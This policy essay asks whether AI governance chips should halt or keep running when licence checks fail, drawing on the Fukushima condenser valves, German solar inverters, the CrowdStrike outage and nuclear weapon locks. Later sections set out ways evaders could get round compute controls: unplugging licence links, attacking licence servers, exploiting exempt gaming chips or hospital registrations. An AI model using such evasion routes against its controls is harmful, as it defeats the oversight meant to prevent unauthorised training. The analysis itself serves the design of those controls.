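*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the valves' response "fail-dangerous" in that situation and argues that the accident would soon have ended if the condenser had kept operating. But neither condenser was operating when the flood came. Operators had closed valve 3A about three minutes earlier, so the loop was already shut when the signal closed a second valve. Even without the signal, condenser A would have stayed off until operators had electricity to reopen 3A.

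This was partly bad luck. Operators had been opening valve 3A for about two minutes in every seven or eight, so a power failure at a random point in that cycle would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of happening while the condenser was running. If it had been running, the close signal could have stopped cooling that might otherwise have continued for hours.

When operators reopened the valves at 18:18, it was probably too late to prevent damage. In TEPCO's computer model, the water fell to the top of the fuel at 17:46, and core damage began at about 18:00 according to another analysis, which the Nuclear Regulation Authority cites. The government's committee warns that these models simplify what happened, but if they are roughly right, damage began less than two and a half hours after the flood.

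The signal did more harm if it closed the inner valves, 1A and 4A. The operators could reopen 2A once some DC power returned, but they could not reopen the inner valves, which needed AC power. With those valves closed, the condenser would have been of little use that evening even if its tubes were clear.

The mistaken belief that the condenser was working also delayed the response. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee found that the order to prepare fire engines to pump water into the reactor came at about 17:00, but pumping began only at about 4:00 the next morning. At around midnight, staff were ordered to prepare to release pressure from the containment, but they did not release it until about 14:00. The committee thinks earlier action might have limited the damage and the release of radioactive material, but couldn't say whether it would have prevented the explosion at 15:36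 that afternoon. Fire engines could not have helped immediately, because staff first had to lower the pressure in the reactor, which at 20:07 was still about 70 times atmospheric pressure.

The fail-safe logic was a serious design weakness, but it probably didn't cause the core damage by itself. The loss of power had already left the operators unable to restart the condenser in time.

### What changed afterwards

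In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare ways to keep their fuel cool during a long loss of AC power. Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority that September. The agency's new safety rules, in force since July 2013, require backup power and cooling for severe accidents. TEPCO's 2013 reform plan put the loss of Unit 1's condenser first among the lessons from its response to the accident.

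A backup supply makes a detector less likely to lose power, but designers still have to decide what the valves should do if it does. Unit 1 never ran again, so nobody had to decide whether to rewire its condensers.

### One pipe with two safe states

Closing a condenser pipe prevents it from releasing radioactive steam, but the pipe has to be open to cool the reactor. The designers gave priority to containing the steam whenever the detector lost power. On an ordinary day this would have done little harm, because a fault in one detector's supply would have left other ways to cool the reactor. But a flood that disabled the detectors also disabled the pumps, which made the condenser far more important. The condenser could cool the reactor without electricity, but its valves received a signal to close when the detectors lost power.

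Unit 2 also lost power, and its operators could not tell whether its steam-driven cooling system was working either. That system was still running at noon on 13 March, almost two days later. Leaving equipment in its last state can therefore work very well, if it was in the right state when the power failed.

A better detector could have distinguished a burst pipe from a loss of power. The plant's pressure sensors used a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, so even the lowest reading produced some current, and zero indicated a fault. A rupture detector built this way could have closed the valves for a burst and raised an alarm for a loss of power. The designers could then have decided separately what the valves should do when the detector lost power. They would still have had to make that decision, because an earthquake can break a pipe and its detector together.

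The reactor's safety valves avoided the problem because they needed no signal. Steam pushed them open against a spring when the pressure was high enough. The pressure reading at 20:07 was close to the level at which they open, which suggests they were still working more than four hours after the flood.

A governance chip could create the same conflict if its processor ran software that monitored a chemical plant for leaks. Shutting down would prevent unauthorised AI training, but the leak monitor would need to stay on, especially in a disaster that had also cut the link to the authoriser. Designers could make the chip halt only when it received a signed refusal. If it received no message, it would fall back to a baseline ruleset that allowed the monitor but not the training.

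## German solar inverters set to disconnect together

At Fukushima, a flood triggered a protective rule at one reactor. In Germany, grid rules gave hundreds of thousands of solar installations the same protective rule, which was to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. One rooftop system disconnecting makes no difference to the grid, but by 2011 so many systems shared this setting that together they could have caused a blackout across much of Europe. Engineers found the problem, and the government had the systems changed before the rule caused a blackout.

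### What the inverters measured

Europe's mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. Large spinning generators in power stations set this frequency, and they all turn in step. When power stations supply more electricity than people use, the surplus energy speeds up the generators and the frequency rises. When supply falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

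The continental grid stretches from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey. Its frequency is the same everywhere, apart from fluctuations lasting a few seconds, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators. An inverter, which converts a solar panel's direct current into alternating current, therefore measures the same frequency in Bavaria as in Lisbon.

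The cut-off was meant to protect repair workers. If a fault separates a street from the main grid, its solar panels could keep the cables live. A small isolated network seldom balances supply and demand for long, so an unusual frequency is a useful sign of isolation. But a surplus across the whole continent produces the same reading, and the inverter can't distinguish the two, much as a governance chip can't distinguish an outage from a refusal.

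Germany introduced the requirement in 2005 and 2006, when solar power was negligible, according to Michael Döring of Ecofys, a consultancy that co-wrote the official study of the problem. By late 2012 the country had about 31 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, around 70% of it on the low-voltage network where the rule applied. The rule became more dangerous with each new system that followed it, because more capacity would disconnect at the same time.

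### Three times the reserve

*Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), says about 9 GW of solar power could have disconnected at once, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations produce. The European reserve could cover a sudden loss of up to 3 GW. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW, perhaps partly because Germans had installed more panels since the 2011 study.

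Suppose German solar panels are producing 9 GW, and the grid has a surplus of 2 GW when its frequency reaches 50.2 Hz. Disconnecting 2 GW of solar power would restore the balance. But under the old rule, all 9 GW disconnects, and the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve.

The frequency would then fall steeply. At 49 Hz, the grid automatically starts cutting off consumers to save the rest of the system. ENTSO-E's simulations showed that until the repairs were complete, the first round of cuts would not prevent a collapse when small generators were producing a lot of power.

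Frequencies this high were rare but possible. Döring notes that Germany reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, when it had far less solar power to lose. Ordinary events could also combine to bring the grid close to that level. ENTSO-E's records show that the frequency settled at around 50.1 Hz at midday on 4 May 2012, and that a sudden loss of 2 GW of consumption raised it by 0.08 Hz on 4 July. If the two events had coincided, the frequency would have reached about 50.18 Hz, and the rise would have been larger at a time of low demand.

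### The retrofit

Manufacturers could give new systems safer settings from April 2011 and had to from January 2012. Systems already installed still had the old settings. *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (September 2011), a statement from VDE FNN, the grid forum of Germany's electrical engineering association, recommended changing about 315,000 of them. It estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system.

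Most repairs needed only new software or settings, but an electrician usually had to visit. VDE FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) explains that remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kilowatts. It estimated that electricians could repair 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month and would need about three years.

The government made the work compulsory in July 2012 through the *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie, 2012). Work on the largest systems had to be finished by the end of August 2013, and on the smallest by the end of 2014. Low-voltage systems of 10 kilowatts or less, typical of single-family homes, were exempt, as was any inverter that would have needed replacing. Owners didn't pay for the work, but Döring says they could lose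 their guaranteed electricity price if they refused to cooperate.

By then Döring put the number of systems at about 400,000. Repairing them all in the 29 months before the final deadline would have meant nearly 14,000 a month, well above the study's estimate of what was feasible. In December 2014 ENTSO-E expected the German programme and a similar one in Italy to finish at the end of 2015, or possibly 2016.

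Even then, 8.2 GW of small generators across the continent would disconnect at 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E calculated that the grid could tolerate the sudden loss of at most 4.5 GW of actual output at that frequency, which corresponds to about 6 GW of capacity. Because Germany shared the grid with other countries, it could not protect itself by repairing only its own inverters. In *Dispersed generation and security of supply in the region of Continental Europe* (January 2015), ENTSO-E urged other countries to start their own retrofits by July.

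Low frequency posed a similar problem. BMWi reports that German wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. In one of ENTSO-E's simulations, the loss of solar power at 50.2 Hz pulled the frequency down to 49.5 Hz within seconds, and more than 5 GW of further generation disconnected. The government extended the ordinance to about 21,000 of the plants set to disconnect at 49.5 Hz.

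### Gradual response and staggered thresholds

The preferred repair was for each inverter to reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz. Suppose each inverter cuts 4% for every 0.1 Hz. The 9 GW of panels in the earlier example would then cut 360 megawatts (MW) at 50.3 Hz and 1,800 MW at 50.7 Hz. The 2 GW surplus would be gone just below 50.8 Hz even if no power station reduced its output, and the reductions would then stop. As the frequency fell, the panels would increase their output again.

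Many older inverters could only be on or off, so the ordinance staggered the frequency thresholds at which they disconnected. Some low-voltage models received one of eight thresholds from 50.3 to 51.0 Hz. Models that allowed finer settings received one of eight other thresholds, such as 50.25 or 50.35 Hz. Grid operators had to spread the thresholds evenly over the affected capacity in each control area.

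If operators divided the 9 GW equally among the first eight points, each group would have 1,125 MW. The group set to 50.3 Hz would disconnect and leave a surplus of 875 MW. If the frequency kept rising, the next group would disconnect at 50.4 Hz and turn the surplus into a shortage of 250 MW, which the reserve could easily cover. The other six groups would stay connected.

| Frequency | Disconnected under the old rule | Reduction with gradual response | Disconnected with staggered thresholds |
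|---|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 9,000 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 50.3 Hz | 9,000 MW | 360 MW | 1,125 MW |
| 50.4 Hz | 9,000 MW | 720 MW | 2,250 MW |
| 50.8 Hz | 9,000 MW | 2,160 MW | 6,750 MW |
| 51.0 Hz | 9,000 MW | 2,880 MW | 9,000 MW |

The staggered fleet responds in larger steps and more steeply, but in both cases the response depends on the size of the surplus.

Reconnection also has to be gradual, because 9 GW returning at once could push the frequency straight back up. The ordinance lets each staggered inverter reconnect when the frequency falls back to its own threshold, after a delay of at least 30 seconds. ENTSO-E recommended a stricter rule for small plants in general, under which they would wait until the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for one to five minutes, then increase output by no more than 20% of the maximum per minute.

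### From disconnecting to riding through

Grid codes have since moved towards ride-through, where a generator stays connected during a disturbance and helps to correct it if possible. Gradual output reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped to stabilise the grid's frequency, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*.

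These rules dealt mainly with frequency, but on 28 April 2025 a rapid rise in voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official inquiry, describes how wind and solar plants disconnected in three steps of 355, 727 and 928 MW within about 20 seconds. The plants had been helping hold the voltage down, so each loss raised it further and caused more plants to disconnect.

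The inquiry found many interacting causes. Poor voltage control was the most important, but protective settings also contributed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Data from two manufacturers showed that rooftop systems also disconnected. Grid operators could not observe these systems directly. They saw net demand on local grids rise by about 317 MW just before the first large loss, but Enlit, an energy trade publication, notes that some or all of the rise could have been a real increase in consumption.

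Staggered thresholds work when each disconnection relieves the condition that triggered it, as losing some solar power relieves a surplus. They would not have stopped the cascade in Spain, where each disconnection made the condition worse and so helped to trip the remaining plants.

The inquiry therefore recommended that small solar systems stay connected when voltage is high. The European Commission's draft *Establishing a network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), published in July, would require this of new small generators because of their "cumulative effect on grid stability". Giner Folqués, in *Wind & Solar Track*, expects the final version to take effect at the end of 2026 or in early 2027.

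The draft also shows how to choose a grace period when the length of an ordinary disturbance is known. Europe's grid protection usually clears a fault within 150 milliseconds. The draft lets countries require generators to stay connected for up to 250 milliseconds, which is long enough to stay connected through most faults.

### Governance chips with the same trigger

If governance chips shared an expiry date, every chip with an accurate clock would halt in the same second, just as the inverters were set to disconnect at the same grid frequency. Identical tamper sensors could also trip together in a heatwave.

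Staggering licence expiry dates would help, but the dates should be spread within each country and each important group of users, as the German thresholds were spread within each control area. Otherwise one country's chips might all halt in the first week of a dispute while its rival's kept running for another month.

A regulator could also copy ENTSO-E's limit on how much generation may share a disconnection threshold, for example by capping the share of licensed computing whose licences expire on the same day at 5%. The German rule became dangerous as more solar was installed, without anyone changing it, so someone would have to keep checking that share as more hardware was licensed.

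But staggering protects chips less well than inverters. The first solar systems to disconnect reduce the surplus, so the others may never have to. Halting the first chips does nothing to fix a broken licence server, so the rest will halt in turn unless somebody repairs it. The early halts are useful mainly as a warning. They could also make the later ones happen sooner, because Petrie's licences count operations, and an operator who moves work from halted chips to idle ones will use up the remaining allowances faster.

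A mass halt could also disturb the electricity grid. ENTSO-E treats a sudden loss of up to 2 GW of consumption as a normal incident that the continental grid must withstand. If an AI chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 million chips stopping together would cut consumption by about 2 GW. Spreading the halts over several minutes would avoid such a sudden drop without giving smugglers much extra time, and operators could also restart the chips gradually.

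A gradual response would also give operators a warning. A chip could lose 10% of its original speed each day after its licence expired, and stop on the tenth. An honest data centre would lose a tenth of its computing on the first day of an outage, but a smuggler would get extra work equal to four and a half days at full speed.

Engineers who designed ride-through for inverters did not have to worry that owners would cause a grid disturbance on purpose. A solar owner earns very little from a few more minutes of production and can't change the frequency of a continent's grid. But a smuggler can stop a chip from receiving its licence by unplugging a cable, and profits for as long as the chip keeps running. Inverter owners also had good reason to accept a retrofit, because refusing could cost them their guaranteed price. A smuggler would never volunteer for a retrofit that made a chip easier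 to stop.

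## Comparing the cost of halting with the cost of evasion

A governance chip can't distinguish an accidental fault from evasion, so any fixed response to a failed check will sometimes be wrong. Designers therefore have to compare the harm of halting legitimate work with the harm of letting evasion continue.

Let q be the probability that a failed check means evasion, M the harm from a wrongful run and H the harm from a wrongful halt. Failing open costs q × M on average, and failing closed costs (1 − q) × H. Halting is better when

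q × M > (1 − q) × H

which is the same as saying that M must be more than (1 − q)/q times H.

Suppose accidental faults cause 10,000 failed checks in a year and evaders cause 100. Then q, the share of failed checks caused by evaders, is just under 1%, and halting makes sense only if a wrongful run does more than 100 times as much harm as a wrongful halt.

For an AI chip, H depends mostly on whether the halt is temporary. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use prices of about $2 an hour to rent an H100 and $30,000 to buy one. At those prices, a three-day halt wastes about $144 of computing per chip, and M would have to exceed $14,400 per evading chip. If the chip permanently disables itself, H is $30,000 and M would have to exceed $3 million.

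Bricking is easier to justify when q, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is high. IFP, an American think tank, proposes an enclosure that bricks a chip when it detects tampering. If nine in ten tamper alarms were real attacks, bricking would be justified if M exceeded about $3,300. If one in a hundred were real, M would again have to exceed about $3 million.

### Estimating q

Nobody has measured q for a governance chip, because no such system is in use. The evidence on related methods is also thin. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

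Waiting usually makes q clearer. In the earlier example of a million tracked chips, M had to be about three times H to justify a halt after one day, but only 0.3 times H after a month. But waiting is worthwhile only if a month of evasion does limited harm.

The authoriser can also investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then inspecting the suspicious site more closely, then using more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, at a potentially high economic cost. They would also allow partial penalties, so that a state couldn't cheat through a long series of small, ambiguous violations.

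The chip's default also affects q. Many evaders will unplug the cable if doing so gives them unrestricted computing, as it does when chips fail open, but few will bother if chips fail closed and they gain nothing. A regulator running a fail-closed system might therefore see 10,000 honest faults and only five evaders in its records, and conclude that halting is pointless. But another 95 evaders might appear as soon as it switched the chips to fail open. The rule should therefore use the q that would apply if the chips failed open.

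### When every check fails at once

The discussion so far has covered devices that fail independently. If devices share a root of trust, one fault can stop them all, and H then grows faster than the number of devices.

Losses grow faster than the number of machines that stop, partly because machines have to wait for repairs. Suppose technicians can repair 1,000 machines a day. If 10,000 machines stop together, the average wait is five days and the owners lose 50,000 machine-days. If 100,000 stop, the average wait is 50 days and the owners lose 5 million machine-days, a hundred times the loss for ten times as many machines. The owners also run out of substitutes. A nurse can use another computer if one crashes, but not if they all do.

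M doesn't grow in proportion either. A hundred evaders with one chip each can't train a leading AI model, while one evader with 10,000 chips might do something dangerous. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to stop unauthorised use on that scale.

A mass failure also lowers q. If a broken licence server makes a million chips fail their checks, and the same 100 evaders are among them, only one failure in 10,000 is due to evasion. To justify halting, M would have to be about 10,000 times H, even before allowing for the slower repairs. This seems to favour letting chips run during a mass outage, but doing so would give evaders a good reason to cause one.

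Under either default, an attacker can trigger the failure. If the chips fail open, someone who wants to train a forbidden model can attack the licence server and escape control for as long as it stays down. If they fail closed, the same attack stops everyone's chips, which would suit a hostile state or a criminal who wants a ransom. Failing closed probably attracts more attackers, because an extortionist doesn't need any chips, while someone who wants unlicensed computing needs thousands of them to benefit.

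Deliberate outages can also last much longer than accidental ones. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals forced to use backup procedures after a cyberattack do so for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to reduce the danger from a hostile authoriser. Each state would approve licences for its own chips with a small set of approval devices, and a foreign inspector would monitor everything the devices signed. The inspector could detect a licence for a secret data centre but couldn't block legitimate licences by refusing to sign. The state would keep spare approval devices in secure places in case someone sabotaged the others. The scheme gives up the power to halt cheating immediately, so it suits agreements in which detection is enough.

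### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software for protecting the computers of large organisations. The update crashed Windows machines. CrowdStrike corrected it 78 minutes later, but millions of computers had already installed it.

The Falcon outage is probably the best available evidence of what a mass halt costs. Falcon's customers had all given one company the ability to change low-level software on their machines, so one mistake stopped all of them together. Falcon is not a governance chip, though, and the machines did not stop because of a failed check.

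Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because many of these machines ran critical services. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, estimates in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion and banks lost $1.15 billion. Six airlines together lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers lost a combined $36 million. Insurance would cover at most 10% to 20% of the total.

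These figures are uncertain. Delta's chief executive put the airline's loss at $500 million, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online*. That is more than half of Parametrix's estimate for all six airlines, but Delta was preparing to sue and so had a reason to choose a high figure.

Dividing $5.4 billion by 8.5 million devices gives about $635 per device. The true average is probably higher, because the loss figure excludes smaller companies, governments and most of the world, while the device count includes them. Even $635 is about 13 times the cost of renting an H100 for a day. An H100 costs far more than an office computer, but an idle training chip may do much less harm than a failed computer at an airport check-in desk.

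Repairs were slow because many machines crashed before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these in a special mode and delete the faulty file. This required physical access, according to the BBC's *CrowdStrike boss says 97% of crashed systems fixed*. If the 97% applies to Microsoft's count, about 255,000 machines were still down after nearly a week.

Dennis and colleagues describe the outage at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. The health system had about 14,500 devices and recorded 8,647 crashes. Most of the machines recovered after a restart, but 729 needed hands-on repair. The patient record system stayed up, partly because the update arrived at night, when many of its servers were not in use, so a daytime failure could have been much worse.

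Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospitals' internet services and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including some for fetal monitoring and viewing medical images. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than two days. The internet scans can't show whether any patients were harmed, so the estimate omits what could be the largest part of H.

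Multiplying Parametrix's figure by 100 to estimate the cost of every Windows machine stopping gives $540 billion. This might be too high, because most of the other machines matter less than an airline's. It might also be far too low, because in 2024 people could use the other 99% of machines to write, distribute and apply the repair. If every device shared one root, the repair would have to come through independent channels built beforehand.

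### Putting a number on evasion

Supporters of global limits on AI computing argue that M is large enough to justify even very costly halts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a roughly 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction, an estimate they believe many experts share. They point out that governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

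A 10 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If a fail-closed system prevented even a small fraction of those, it would be worth accepting an outage like CrowdStrike's every month.

An economic model supports a weaker version of this. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a benevolent planner would pay at least 10% of the world's consumption every year to remove the risk, even with the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of such warnings.

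Critics can reject the 10% figure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave less. Aarne and Petrie cite a median of at least 5% from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. These are opinions about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record.

A more serious problem is that these estimates cover all of AI development, while the decision rule depends on the harm from one wrongful run. For an evader with 10,000 chips, scaling up the thresholds from the start of this section means that M would have to exceed $144 million to justify a three-day halt and $30 billion to justify bricking. The table shows M for different guesses about how much this evader adds to the risk of extinction, counting only people now alive and valuing each life at an assumed $10 million.

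| Added risk of extinction | Expected deaths | M | What the rule supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $80 billion | Halting or bricking |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $800 million | Halting only |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | $8 million | Neither |

No available evidence can distinguish between these rows. The added risk also depends on what an evader could do without the chips. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and training spread across many sites among the main threats to compute governance. If the evader could do nearly the same with uncontrolled hardware, halting the controlled chips would prevent very little.

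M can also change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause frontier AI development while the supply of computing keeps growing. As the supply grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last only through month 18.9. A grace period that was safe at the start of a pause might therefore be too long two years later.

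H may also include a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, although they think the current path is riskier. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power. If control over a worldwide halt helped one government permanently dominate the others, H would be enormous. Counting catastrophes only in M would make halting look better than it is.

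### How many signatures to require

Because the costs of halting and evasion are both so uncertain, a design that works well across a wide range of estimates is especially valuable. Requiring signatures from several independent authorisers can achieve this.

Suppose that when a renewal is due, each of three signers has a 1% chance of being unavailable and a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker can use its key. If any one signature is enough (1-of-3), honest chips halt only when all three signers are unavailable, which has a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. But an attacker needs to compromise only one signer, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three must sign (3-of-3), the two probabilities swap.

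With 2-of-3, either error requires at least two signers to fail. The probability of each error is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is more than 30 times lower than with a single signer.

| Signatures required | Wrongful halt | Wrongful run | Wrongful halt, some shared failures | Wrongful run, some shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 0.10% | 2.78% |
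| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 2.78% | 0.10% |

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 lowers the probability of a wrongful run by 0.0297 percentage points and raises the probability of a wrongful halt by 2.94 points. The change is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful run is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful halt. Likewise, 1-of-3 is better than 2-of-3 only if a wrongful halt is more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful run. Between these two thresholds, 2-of-3 is the best choice, so designers don't need precise values of M and H to choose it.

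The last two columns show the results if one in ten of each signer's failures has a cause that affects all three, such as a bug in shared software. The chance of a wrongful halt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand under 1-of-3, and roughly quadruples under 2-of-3. If every failure were shared, the chance would be the same with three signers as with one.

Real signers could easily be this closely linked. They might buy the same security modules or install the same security software. Estonia's cards and many laptops, for example, used the same faulty library. Attackers would look for such links. An attacker who takes over a signer can also refuse to sign honest licences. If that makes each signer unavailable 2% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of a wrongful halt under 2-of-3 rises to about 0.12%.

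The arithmetic is less useful when the signers are governments, because a state's refusal is a political decision with no stable 1% probability, and two allies may well refuse together. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting an operating licence signed by any one of several major states, so that anyone's chips would stop only if all of those states refused to sign. Their basic design requires every approver to sign changes to the rules. Both choices make sense if the main fear is that one state will disable another's chips.

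### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons can also fail catastrophically in two ways. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. Engineers often call this the "always/never" requirement.

Weapon designers use different mechanisms for the two parts, and more than one for "never" alone. To prevent accidents, they keep stray electricity away from the parts that cause a detonation, and use arming signals that a fire or lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. They also include components that fail early in a fire, so that the weapon becomes inoperable before the heat can disable its other protections.

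Deliberate misuse requires different measures. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes design features, procedures and security rules that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. One of these is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code. A thief without the code can't use the weapon, but the lock doesn't have to distinguish a lightning strike from an order.

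Each locked weapon fails closed. The country meets the "always" requirement mainly outside the lock, with reliable components, several ways to send orders and enough weapons that one failure doesn't matter. Designers of governance chips could do something similar, using the licence check to stop stolen chips and relying on a baseline ruleset, backup signers and spare machines outside the scheme to keep essential services running.

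Nuclear weapon locks are an imperfect comparison, because a weapon is almost always idle. A lock that stays shut on an ordinary day disrupts nothing, whereas a halted AI chip loses revenue every hour. The locks are also weakest in a war. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike, because fighting requires flexibility that conflicts with tight control. An authoriser that issued emergency licences during a crisis would face the same problem, since evaders could obtain some of them when the authoriser was least able to investigate.

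### Defaults for different devices

Since M and H vary so much between devices, one default for all of them would be a mistake.

| Device | When a check fails | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large training cluster | Keep running for a few days, then halt without damage | M may be very large, and a short halt is cheap |
| Phone | Keep running | M is tiny, and people need phones in emergencies |
| Hospital equipment | Keep working, raise an alarm and refuse unverified software | A halt can injure patients |
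| Grid controller | Keep the last verified settings and ignore unverified commands | A mass halt or a false command could cause a blackout |

A large training cluster is the strongest case for failing closed. Operators save a run's progress regularly, so a halt usually means redoing a few hours of work and leaving the chips idle for a while. The authoriser can stagger expiry dates to avoid stopping every cluster at once. Keeping training chips in their own buildings also helps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre in an emergency would harm others if it also held important non-AI computing.

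Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only on specialised AI chips, never on personal communication devices such as phones. The CrowdStrike outage shows another benefit of leaving phones out. ECU Health had recently given mobile phones to clinical staff, and many of the phones were unaffected, so nurses could still give patients their medication where nearby computers had crashed.

Hospital equipment and grid controllers can fail open for their current job and fail closed for changes. An infusion pump whose certificate has expired should go on delivering the dose a nurse has set, but it shouldn't install a new program from an unknown source. A grid controller should keep following its last verified settings. This doesn't help if an attacker has already changed the settings, so both also need simple local safety limits that work without a signature.

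### Exempt devices as a way to evade control

One objection to these exemptions is that evaders will move to whatever is exempt, for example by filling a warehouse with gaming chips or registering a training cluster as a hospital.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the best gaming chips are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips, and may be more cost-effective, but they would still exempt gaming chips. They think an organisation that bought enough of them to rival a major AI company would take a noticeable share of the market, and that inspectors or intelligence agencies would probably find the site. They also think that training very powerful models across huge numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

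A small exemption can be tested against the limits in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and allow up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

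An evader could pass the monitoring threshold quickly but would need much longer to break the ban. Ten hidden clusters working together could break the ban in about ten weeks, if slow connections between them didn't waste much of their computing. The exemption is reasonable now, but the limit would have to fall as training methods became more efficient.

The objection is stronger when applied to people who want to use a dangerous model rather than train one. Sixteen H100s are enough to run DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two capable models that anyone can download. Aarne and Petrie expect the same kind of hardware to keep malicious users from getting the most powerful models, which would leave those users nothing very dangerous to run on a small exempt cluster. That protection fails if a company publishes such a model or someone steals and leaks it. Putting governance chips in new gaming hardware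 wouldn't solve this, because millions of older chips would still work without a licence.

Abuse by smugglers posing as hospitals is easier to prevent. The authoriser could exempt a kind of use rather than an owner. Baker and colleagues mention locking chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training. A hospital could run its approved models on such a group during a licensing outage, but a smuggler who registered as a hospital would get chips that were little use for training a new model.
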